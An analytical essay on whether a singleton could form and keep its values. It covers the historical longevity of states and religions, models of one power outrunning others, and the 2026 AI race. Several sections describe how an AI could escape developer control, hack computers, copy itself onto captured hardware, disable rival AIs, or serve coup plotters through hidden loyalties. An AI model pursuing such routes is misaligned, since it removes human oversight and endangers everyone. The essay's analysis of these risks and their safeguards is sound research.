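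When one country tries to unite the others by force, they may join together against it. Chase-Dunn and Inoue give the examples of Napoleonic France and twentieth-century Germany, which tried to conquer the other leading states and lost to coalitions that included the main commercial powers of their day. Chase-Dunn and Inoue think capitalism helps explain this. Britain and the Netherlands drew their wealth from trade, finance and distant colonies, so they gained more from keeping Europe divided than from conquering their neighbours.

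In earlier systems, coalitions often failed to stop a conqueror. In 221 BC the state of Qin finished conquering its Chinese rivals. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, studied eight cases from more than two thousand years of history, including Rome, ancient India and East Asia, and found no general tendency for power to return to balance. Tomasik also notes that weaker countries may join a rising power instead of resisting it. The European cases therefore show that coalitions can stop a conqueror, but don't establish that they generally do. Those coalitions also needed years to win, and they had that time only because the aggressor's lead was not overwhelming.

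### How long political orders and religions have lasted

The second step of the reply requires a singleton to keep its values. Taagepera defines a polity's duration as the time it spends above half of its stable maximum size. Among 78 large polities whose duration had ended, the median was 130 years, with no trend over five thousand years. Sixteen polities lasted 300 years or more. Elam, in what is now Iran, may have lasted 1,100 years, but the evidence for it is poor. The best-documented long survivor is the Parthian and Sassanid succession in Iran, at 700 years.

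If large polities run the same risk of decline every year, a median of 130 years implies a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year, and 16 out of 78 should reach 300 years, which matches Taagepera's count. This rough check shows no sign that large polities became safer the longer they held power. We would expect them to if rulers had often used a decade of security to secure their power for a century. At this rate, about one in 200 would last a thousand years.

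Rapid growth may shorten a polity's life. Taagepera's data roughly fit the formula D = 25 × √R, where D is the polity's duration in years and R is the number of years it takes to grow from 20 to 80 per cent of its full size. A polity that took 25 years to grow would last about 125 years, and one that took a century would last about 250. The relationship is weak and the shortest rise times are unreliable, so applying the formula to a power that took over the world in months would be rash.

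These figures probably overstate how long values last, because Taagepera tracks territory and ignores changes of regime. He counts China as one polity from the Manchu emperors to the People's Republic, and Russia as one from the tsars through the communists to the present federation. Constitutions come closer to recording what rulers are supposed to value. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that national constitutions written since 1789 last less than twenty years on average. The United States constitution is an exception, but it permitted slavery until 1865.

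Religions have done much better. Buddhism is about 2,500 years old and Christianity about 2,000, and both have outlived every state that adopted them in their early centuries. They survived partly by spreading across many countries, so that no single defeat could destroy them, and partly by changing. Tomasik suspects that early Christians would regard many of today's liberal churches as heretical. Someone who wants the far future to care about suffering would gain little if a movement kept its name and ceremonies but lost its concern for suffering.

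Foreign conquest ended many political orders. Spanish invaders destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires within about fifteen years. A singleton would by definition be safe from this. But many other orders broke up from within. Harsha's empire in northern India fell apart soon after his death in the 640s. The Mongol empire, then the largest in history, split into rival states in 1310, though no outside power had defeated it, and Chinese rebels drove its rulers out of China in 1368. Removing foreign rivals would not have saved either empire.

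Carneiro gives small-scale examples of the internal problem. The paramount chief of Coosa, in what is now the state of Georgia, left the chiefs he conquered in office because it was convenient. In the sixteenth century one of them stopped paying tribute and broke away, and Coosa had to ask Spanish soldiers for help. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when English settlers arrived, avoided this by replacing local chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons. A ruler with obedient machines might solve the problem more completely, but past rulers all had to govern through people who could disobey.

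### Tomasik's argument from typicality

Tomasik also argues more generally that it would be very surprising if people in the twenty-first century happened to be the ones whose values last for billions of years more. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, and almost none of the creatures that have lived so far fixed their values for those that followed. He compares expecting to be the exception to believing that you are the cleverest person alive. Somebody has to be, but nearly everyone who believes it about himself is wrong.

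This is a good reason to start with a low probability, but how low it should stay depends on the evidence. Fish and small mammals had no way to fix their descendants' values in place, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about a generation that might have one. Suppose someone starts by giving this century a one in 10,000 chance of being when values become permanent. If she then finds evidence a thousand times more likely in such a century than in any other, her probability should rise to about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the dispute is over how strong the evidence is. Many earlier generations also believed they were at the turning point of history.

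The argument gives more reason to doubt that present values will survive than to doubt that a singleton would fix the values of its own time after the long drift Tomasik expects.

### The roulette reply

William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, answers that constant change in the past need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot. Tomasik similarly compares values to a golf ball that rolls until it drops into a hole and stays there, but he adds that the ball may never fall into one, or something may knock it out again.

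The roulette comparison shows that past change alone does not imply endless change, but not that society resembles a roulette wheel. The ball stops because friction uses up its energy, so MacAskill needs a reason to expect the causes of social change to weaken too. He argues that rulers have died, failed to pass on their values, and faced foreign rivals and unexpected inventions, and that future technology might remove each of these limits.

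In the same comparison, a slight push at the start of a spin may well change where the ball lands, but nobody can predict where that will be. A push can have a predictable effect only once the ball has slowed down. Similarly, a campaigner who works long before values settle may affect the outcome without being able to steer it towards a better one.

### Rulers who suppressed rival beliefs

MacAskill also argues that people in power would make their values permanent if they could, since they have so often tried. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, in 1209. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people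 between 1936 and 1938, and Pol Pot abolished religion in Cambodia in the 1970s.

The examples are good evidence that rulers wanted to make their values last, but mixed evidence that they succeeded. Mary's policy ended when she died, because she could not choose a successor who shared her faith. Stalin's successor denounced him within three years of his death. Pol Pot lost power when Vietnam invaded, and Buddhism returned to Cambodia. Death, succession and foreign invasion undid these rulers' work, and MacAskill thinks technology could remove these limits, among others.

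The crusade against the Cathars had one lasting effect, which is that Catharism did not come back even after the Catholic Church lost its religious monopoly in western Europe. Destroying a belief may be easier than preserving one, because a belief has to be passed on in every generation and a single break can end it. Concern for suffering could be lost in the same way. A singleton hostile to it might need to suppress it only until the last people who shared it had died.

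### The limits of a record without AI

Nobody has observed a singleton, so history cannot directly measure how fast values would fade inside one. The historical record is also too short to test the rate in the worked example. Even if one state had kept the same values for all 5,000 years of recorded history, we could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only fading rates above about 0.06 per cent a year. The worked example assumes a rate six hundred times lower. Defending such a low rate therefore requires explaining how a singleton would prevent each cause of change.

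Past advances in control offer an indirect test. Taagepera finds three jumps in the size of the largest polities, though he is less sure of the last. The earliest states formed around 3000 BC. Around 600 BC, Persian rulers learned to govern through provincial officials and sped up their messages with relay stations. Chinese rulers later divided provincial authority among three officials who watched one another. After 1600, the compass and then the telegraph helped European states hold territory across oceans. A new technology of control could therefore bring unification much sooner than a smooth curve suggests, and AI is an obvious candidate. But the median duration of the largest polities stayed at about 130 years, even as they grew from less than 1 per cent of the world's land to more than a quarter.

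## Models of how one actor could outrun all others

Advanced AI might produce a singleton by at least four routes. An AI system could take control for itself, a leading state could dominate the others, a small group could seize power with AI's help, or governments could create a common authority by treaty. The first three routes depend on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

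### Four routes to a singleton

To take over, an AI system would have to pursue goals of its own, escape its developers' control, and become strong enough to disable every government and every rival AI. Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* describes one way it could gain strength, which is to break into other people's computers, use them to improve its algorithms, and then break into better-defended ones. An AI might also gain more from conquest than a human would. A human who kills a skilled rival can't use the rival's skills, but an AI can copy itself onto captured hardware and use it straight away. The takeover would fail if the developers noticed in time and shut the system down, or if other AI systems of similar strength joined forces to punish it. Likely victims could also rig their hardware to become useless when captured.

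A leading state would need to build superintelligence well before anyone else and keep it to itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to succeed might quickly automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage competing projects. Other countries would have to act before this happened. They could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make advanced chips to make the leader share its AI. A private company is less likely to get that far, because its own government could monitor it and take it over by force.

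A small group that wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle, provided it obeyed the group. A president might order military AI systems to obey him personally. Executives might keep their company's best system for themselves, or engineers might build a secret loyalty into systems that others later put in charge of weapons and government offices. Forethought warns that AGI from a private company could end up answering to the chief executive, who might outwit or ignore the board. Safeguards include AI systems that refuse illegal orders, independent inspections for hidden loyalties, and equally capable AI for courts, legislatures and rival companies. A successful coup would give the group only one country, and to create a singleton it would still have to overcome the rest of the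 world, as any leading state would.

The treaty route would require governments to give up control of the most powerful AI and to be able to check that nobody was building it in secret. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies that develops AGI together. The coalition could include the whole supply chain for advanced chips and would have fewer potential enemies than a single country, so it would be harder for outsiders to stop. Mistrust is the main obstacle, as it was for the world federation movement after 1945. Forethought doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a project run by all countries. It recommends that the coalition's rules expire after a set period and that each member's share of the votes stay fixed, since a country could otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

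These routes would preserve different influences. Someone campaigning to protect digital minds could affect a treaty through ordinary politics, but would have little influence over a handful of plotters. After an AI takeover, the campaign would matter only if it had affected how the developers trained that AI. But a sudden takeover might leave less time for influence to fade.

### The feedback argument

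The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how many people now extend this into an argument about world power. On this view, progress accelerates once AI does most AI research, and whoever reaches that point first gains a growing lead. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as drone swarms, missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, and forces everyone else to stop developing AI.

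Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive". To illustrate, suppose the leader is six months ahead and AI ability, on some scale, doubles every year. The leader's AI is then 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to expect such an acceleration. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI could do was growing more than 500 times as fast in early 2025. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort should start to grow at closer to the AI rate. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in under a decade. At that pace, a country one year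 ahead would have a lead worth more than ten years of ordinary progress.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose an AI system twice as able does research twice as fast. If the next doubling of ability requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it will take three quarters as long, and progress will speed up. If it requires three times as much, it will take 1.5 times as long, and progress will slow down. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects diminishing returns of this kind. He thinks that these, along with hardware limits and narrow gaps between competitors, make several powers more likely than one.

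Experiments and computing power also limit how fast a leader can advance. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run on a fixed stock of chips, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress would be slower in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive, than in mathematics or computer science. AI might help by designing better chips, but someone would still have to make them, and Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build. A leader might therefore race ahead in software, then have to wait for hardware while its rivals catch up.

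A different objection is that even very fast progress may not stay with one actor. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements by many different people and firms. A firm that gets ahead in one respect still depends on what others invent, and others soon learn from it. Hoffman describes how AI progress could spread. The leading project may earn most by selling its discoveries or renting out its AI, and customers can then use that AI to build competitors. Even if the project tries to keep its methods secret, others can reproduce a result more easily once they know it works.

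Hanson's argument is strong when useful knowledge is scattered among many organisations, as it is today. It would be weaker if one company could run a million AI researchers, because many small improvements could then come from a single data centre. Hoffman notes that a leading project might also use all its AI to improve itself instead of maximising its income. But it would still need chips, electricity and factories, and much of the knowledge of how to produce them would remain elsewhere.

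### Could one country outgrow all the others?

A decisive advantage could also come from economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that when two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can replace human workers, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth may keep getting faster. Most economists do not expect a large acceleration. The essay represents it with the formula

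Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after time t, and k sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and neither trade nor copy each other's technology. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown 2.5-fold, and the larger produces 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown about 200-fold, the smaller has grown only threefold, and the larger produces 99 per cent. The formula soon gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period before growth runs into physical limits.

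When countries can trade, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead in this model. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain from AI would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

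No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms in many countries. Breaking off trade would therefore be expensive, but perhaps not for long. If it cut every country's output by two-thirds, a leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that loss in less than two years.

Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had developed, and Britain lost its industrial lead as other countries industrialised. A country that leads in AI would also have strong reasons to sell it abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American system might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the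 robots. To prevent this, the government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks a leader that blocked such sales could probably outgrow the world, but is unsure whether a leader would block them. A group that had taken over the government with AI might be more willing to, as might an alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to become rare once AI does the research, because no human employees will know secrets they could pass to spies. That would help protect the methods used inside a laboratory, but would do less to protect robots and chips, which a buyer can take apart.

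The leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country that produced 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, others could copy all its technology and still never catch up. A single company would find all this much harder. Forethought imagines one with a trillion dollars' worth of factories and machines and nine months before competitors match its AI. To overtake the rest of the world, which has 400 trillion dollars' worth, the company would have to double its stock every month. If the stock doubled once a year, as Forethought had estimated for the period just after AGI, it would reach only about 1.7 trillion dollars after nine months. Forethought now thinks much faster doubling is more plausible, because software may improve enormously first.

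Sytsma studies the same question with a model of two competing blocs. In a simplified version without hardware limits, x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z is its advantage in how widely it uses AI. After any initial head start has ended, they change as follows:

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

λₓ is negative when rivals catch up in technology and positive when the leader's advantage compounds. β measures how much a country learns by using AI, and ρ how much better AI encourages wider use. Even if λₓ and λ_z are both negative, the gaps still grow when β × ρ is larger than λₓ × λ_z. For example, if both gaps would shrink by 20 per cent a year on their own, but β and ρ are both 0.9, then β × ρ is 0.81, λₓ × λ_z is only 0.04, and the lead keeps growing. An economy can therefore pull away even if AI does not directly speed up AI research.

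Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the full model, which includes hardware, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. About a fifth tended back towards equality. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, and in 96 per cent of these extreme cases λₓ was positive, meaning that a technological lead feeds on itself. These shares are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in more than 60 per cent of the simulations. Of the simulations where it was not positive, only about 5 per cent ended with a 100-fold gap.

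The cause of the gap also affects whether anyone can stop it. Sytsma tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. The package prevented a 100-fold gap in 12 per cent of the cases with a positive λₓ and in 93 per cent of the other cases.

Even a 100-fold gap would not make the leader a singleton, and Sytsma stresses that economic dominance does not imply the power to coerce. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, still governs itself. The leader would also have to turn its wealth into a way of disarming others safely and decide to use it.

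### The lag-attack-defence model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this last step, in a draft paper that they circulated for comment. They imagine two AGI systems that each want power and can act on their own. The one that appears first wants to disable the other before it can protect itself. Four lengths of time matter:

- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence.
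- Lag time is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the follower needs to protect itself.

The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The follower is safe after the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time. If takeoff takes equally long for both, it cancels out, and one power prevails when

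attack time < lag time + defence time

Because the follower starts late, it has to defend itself in less time than the leader needs to attack. The leader wins if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack, even if each alone would take less time.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell-shaped distribution and give two examples. The table shows averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The units can be read as days.

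| | Long lag, quick attack | Short lag, slow attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lag time | 60 (3) | 15 (3) |
| Attack time | 6 (1) | 30 (3) |
| Defence time | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| Lag plus defence minus attack | 57 | −12 |
| Probability that one power prevails | Nearly 1 | About 0.003 |

Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days. In the first example, the leader can strike on day 106, but the follower is not safe until day 163. In the second, the follower is safe on day 118, before the leader can strike on day 130. This reversal requires both the shorter lag and the slower attack. The leader would still almost certainly win with a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 6 days, or with a lag of 60 days and an attack time of 30.

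The probabilities are so close to one and zero because the examples assume little uncertainty. In the second example, the average shortfall of 12 days is about 2.75 times the combined standard deviation of 4.4 days. If the standard deviations of the lag and attack times were each 10 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 20 per cent. Anyone unsure of these times should be much less confident about the outcome than the examples suggest.

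Measured gaps between today's developers give a rough idea of the lag, but attack and defence times are harder to estimate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a one-in-ten chance of fixing the flaw the attacker will use. A defender that invests enough to find and fix all ten is safe. Very capable AI might therefore favour attackers at first and defenders later.

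Takeoff time cancels out, which is surprising because Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff could decide the outcome. In his example, two projects are six months apart, and each needs nine months to reach the stage where its AI mainly improves itself, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the self-improvement stage. Bostrom's point holds if success depends on how much more capable the leader is when it strikes, which seems likely. Takeoff time also matters if it differs between developers. A developer that took an extra month to make its AI safe would in effect add a month to its lag.

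### Testing the model's assumptions

The simplest version assumes that the leader knows it is ahead. Suppose the leader is 60 days ahead, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. The leading AI will win if it attacks, but the trailing AI would need 90 days to strike a rival that can protect itself in 20. An AI that thinks it has an even chance of leading therefore has at most a 50 per cent chance of success if it attacks. Preparing an attack could also leave it unprotected against a rival that was already ahead. Secrecy between developers could thus make a first strike less attractive.

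More rivals have a similar effect, because the leader has to defeat them all. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals would have a 59 per cent chance of defeating all five if those chances were independent. They might not be, since a single flaw in software that all five use could expose them all at once.

The leader must also be willing to attack. In a later version of the model, it attacks only if the expected value of doing so is higher than the value of leaving its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 60 and a failed attack 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in three. If retaliation would reduce the value of failure to zero, it needs a chance above 60 per cent. If peace were also worth 95, because the leader could achieve its modest goals without ruling the world, it would need a chance above 95 per cent. Kirk-Giannini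 and Goldstein, who think a world of several powers is safer for humanity, recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker and building AI with limited goals.

A reader of the draft *The Polarity Problem* suggested looking for the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. If the leader can strike before the follower is safe, it should attack regardless of what the follower does. If the follower has enough time to defend itself, no fixed pair of choices is stable. A leader that expects a defence will not attack, a follower that expects no attack will not defend itself, and a leader that expects no defence will attack. In equilibrium, each side chooses partly at random. When the follower would lose much less by defending itself than by being defeated, the leader rarely attacks, but some chance of a singleton remains even though the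 follower could have prevented it.

The two sides might also make a deal. War destroys things that both could have shared, so they should usually be able to find an agreement that each prefers to fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer with two standard reasons why bargaining fails. Each side may hide its strength or bluff, and neither can trust the other to keep its word. If the follower gives up resources to avoid an attack, the leader becomes stronger and may attack anyway. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because an AI's abilities are hard for people to measure. But two AI systems might find a deal easier than human governments would if they could inspect each other's code or change their own goals to bind themselves to a promise. In Hoffman's version, the stronger AI takes on some of the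 weaker one's goals in return for its surrender, which could produce a singleton with mixed values and no war.

In the model, a single attack permanently disables an unprotected rival, and a completed defence protects its owner against all later attacks. This may be roughly right for software that an attacker can delete, but states have backups, spread-out forces and nuclear submarines that can retaliate after a first strike. An attacker that fails may also be able to try again. A leader with a 10 per cent chance of success each year would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten years, if failure did it little harm and its rivals did not improve. Power can therefore stay divided permanently only if defences keep working, and a singleton can be permanent only if the rivals it defeats never recover.

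Finally, the model treats the winner as a single agent. An AI system whose copies share the same goals might come close to being one, but a state or an alliance would not. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state would necessarily remain stable after winning an AI race. Forethought describes how a winning bloc might break up. If 51 people out of 100 with equal resources can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, and a national government could use force against a breakaway group.

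A small group that seized power with AI would have little need to share that power with other people, but it would depend heavily on the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an essay about how such a group could succeed, points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had different goals, it could then keep the power for itself. The result might still be a singleton, but it would preserve the AI's goals, and early efforts that had influenced only the plotters would have no lasting effect.

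## What the present AI race and expert forecasts indicate

A decisive strategic advantage would have to come from a lead that someone already holds or soon gains. In late 2026, no company has a clear lead, but American companies as a group are several months ahead of Chinese ones.

### Gaps between companies and between countries

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of ability. A leading model from June 2024 scores 130 on it, and one from August 2025 scores 150. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Its five-point lead over OpenAI lasted about a week, until GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and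 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* lists the two together at the top (Hong, 2026).

Such short leads have become normal. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but another model overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has changed 17 times since. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from Epoch's data that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The leaders also have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in programming.

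The American lead over China has been larger and steadier. Every model that has topped the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. A government that could direct several American companies would therefore start from a stronger position than any one of those companies.

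The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is another measure of how quickly abilities spread. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated this lag at three months, or about 7 points. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more than most abilities for disabling a rival's AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so Mantell and Stewart place GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, also found that Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model, performed well below the newest leading models.

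The gap between the US and China looks smaller as a percentage than in months. On Epoch's main index, a gap of 8 points out of 169 is less than 5 per cent but takes months to close. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put China 6 per cent behind in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October.

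The estimated lag in months depends on the method. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that the lag differs depending on whether a trailing model is compared with the nearest leading model above it or below it, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gap equals about seven months, but Epoch's direct comparison gives four. Both figures can be right if the leading models have recently improved faster than the trend, and they seem to have. GPT-5.2 scored about 152 points in December 2025 and Fable 5.2 scored 174 eleven months later, a rise of about 24 points a year. This comparison is rough because Epoch revises its scores as new results come in.

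### What widens the leads and what narrows them

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. Spending on this scale limits the race to a few very rich competitors but does not determine which of them will win.

The United States has an advantage over China in chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, and that trade data suggest smugglers moved about 3 billion dollars' worth of chips to China through Malaysia. American export controls evidently leak, but the smuggling also suggests that Chinese companies can't get enough good chips legally. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that China's lag could reach nine months, and cited export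 controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) of the US Congress found that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models through distillation. The method can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is much less useful for overtaking, because it requires a stronger model. It also stops working if the leader keeps its best model private. China's seven-month lag may therefore depend partly on American companies' willingness to sell access to their models, and a leader that wanted to dominate the world would have a strong reason to stop selling it.

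Companies already keep some models unreleased, and public scores miss these. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported in November that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. The gaps between leading companies stay the same if they all hold their best models back for three months, but if only one does so, its real lead is three months longer than it looks.

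Open weights make it harder for any single power to keep a lead in AI. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, so a would-be world power would face opponents whose AI was at most months old. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, thinks the American strategy of building the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. But China could drop that strategy, and if its developers stopped publishing, the newest open models would soon be out of date.

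The number of capable developers matters too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Sabotaging one Chinese developer would leave the others at work. Researchers who move between American companies take their knowledge with them, which probably helps keep the leaders close together.

Regulation can widen or narrow the lead in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Such an order tends to widen the lead because it denies foreign rivals the model's outputs and may let the developer keep using the model internally. A rule that delayed the training or internal use of new models would narrow it. The institute's median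 expert gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This would slow the spread of the model's abilities without necessarily slowing the developer's own research.

### Whether a lead of months would grow

In the lag-attack-defence model, the importance of a lag depends on how it compares with the time an attack and a defence would take, and nobody has measured either. A lag of a few months could therefore be decisive or irrelevant. Its importance also depends on how much progress occurs in those months.

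At 14 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.5 points on Epoch's index. If AI took over most AI research and progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would equal 35 points, almost the whole gap between OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024, 137 points) and Fable 5.2. The leader's systems could then be two and a half years ahead of its rivals' best, measured at the old pace of progress.

A rival that followed the same path three months later would accelerate in the same way, and the gap in points would shrink again once progress slowed. The lead would last only if the time lag grew or the leader acted while the gap was wide.

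Current models can do much of the work of research, but not yet all of it. In October Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. They did best on well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, and fell short on open-ended ones such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong repeated the test with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. Choosing experiments is a large part of AI research, so this weakness could delay full automation. But Epoch's tasks also included graphic design, and AI companies may use stronger models internally than the ones Epoch could test. Stewart notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI programming has soared.

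If being ahead already helped a company pull further ahead, we would expect the gaps to widen. The average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has grown from three months to four, which is a little evidence of this, but such a small change may not last. There is no such evidence among the leading companies. Google was closer to first place in October than at any time since February, and OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within days. So far, progress has sped up for several companies at once. That is some evidence that no company is pulling away today, but weaker evidence about what would happen if one company automated its research well before the others.

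### Surveys of experts

Survey organisers do not appear to have asked how likely a singleton is, or how likely one power is to dominate the world permanently, but several have asked related questions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security answered a survey about AI. In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance the question that comes closest to one about a singleton (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

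| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | If AI progress is rapid, will two more large democracies become authoritarian by 2040? | Median about 25% |
| 59 summit attendees | Will humanity die out or permanently lose power before 2100? | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 350 foreign policy experts, reported by Brandt and Segal | Who will be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035? | 46% of respondents said a few actors; 54% said dozens |
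| 75 researchers surveyed by Clarke and colleagues | If AI causes an existential catastrophe, will the cause be a single hostile AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world? | Median between 10% and 12.5% |

The institute's question counts authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies. There are now two, China and Russia, and the median expert and superforecaster expect about the same number in 2040 if they assume nothing about AI. The 25 per cent figure applies only if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert gives a 5 per cent chance that three or more of today's eight large democracies will have become authoritarian. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

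The forecast is little evidence of whether a singleton will form, because four separate authoritarian powers would not be a singleton. It is more useful for judging what a singleton might value. If one country does come to dominate the world, the chance that it will be a dictatorship depends partly on how many leading countries are dictatorships by then.

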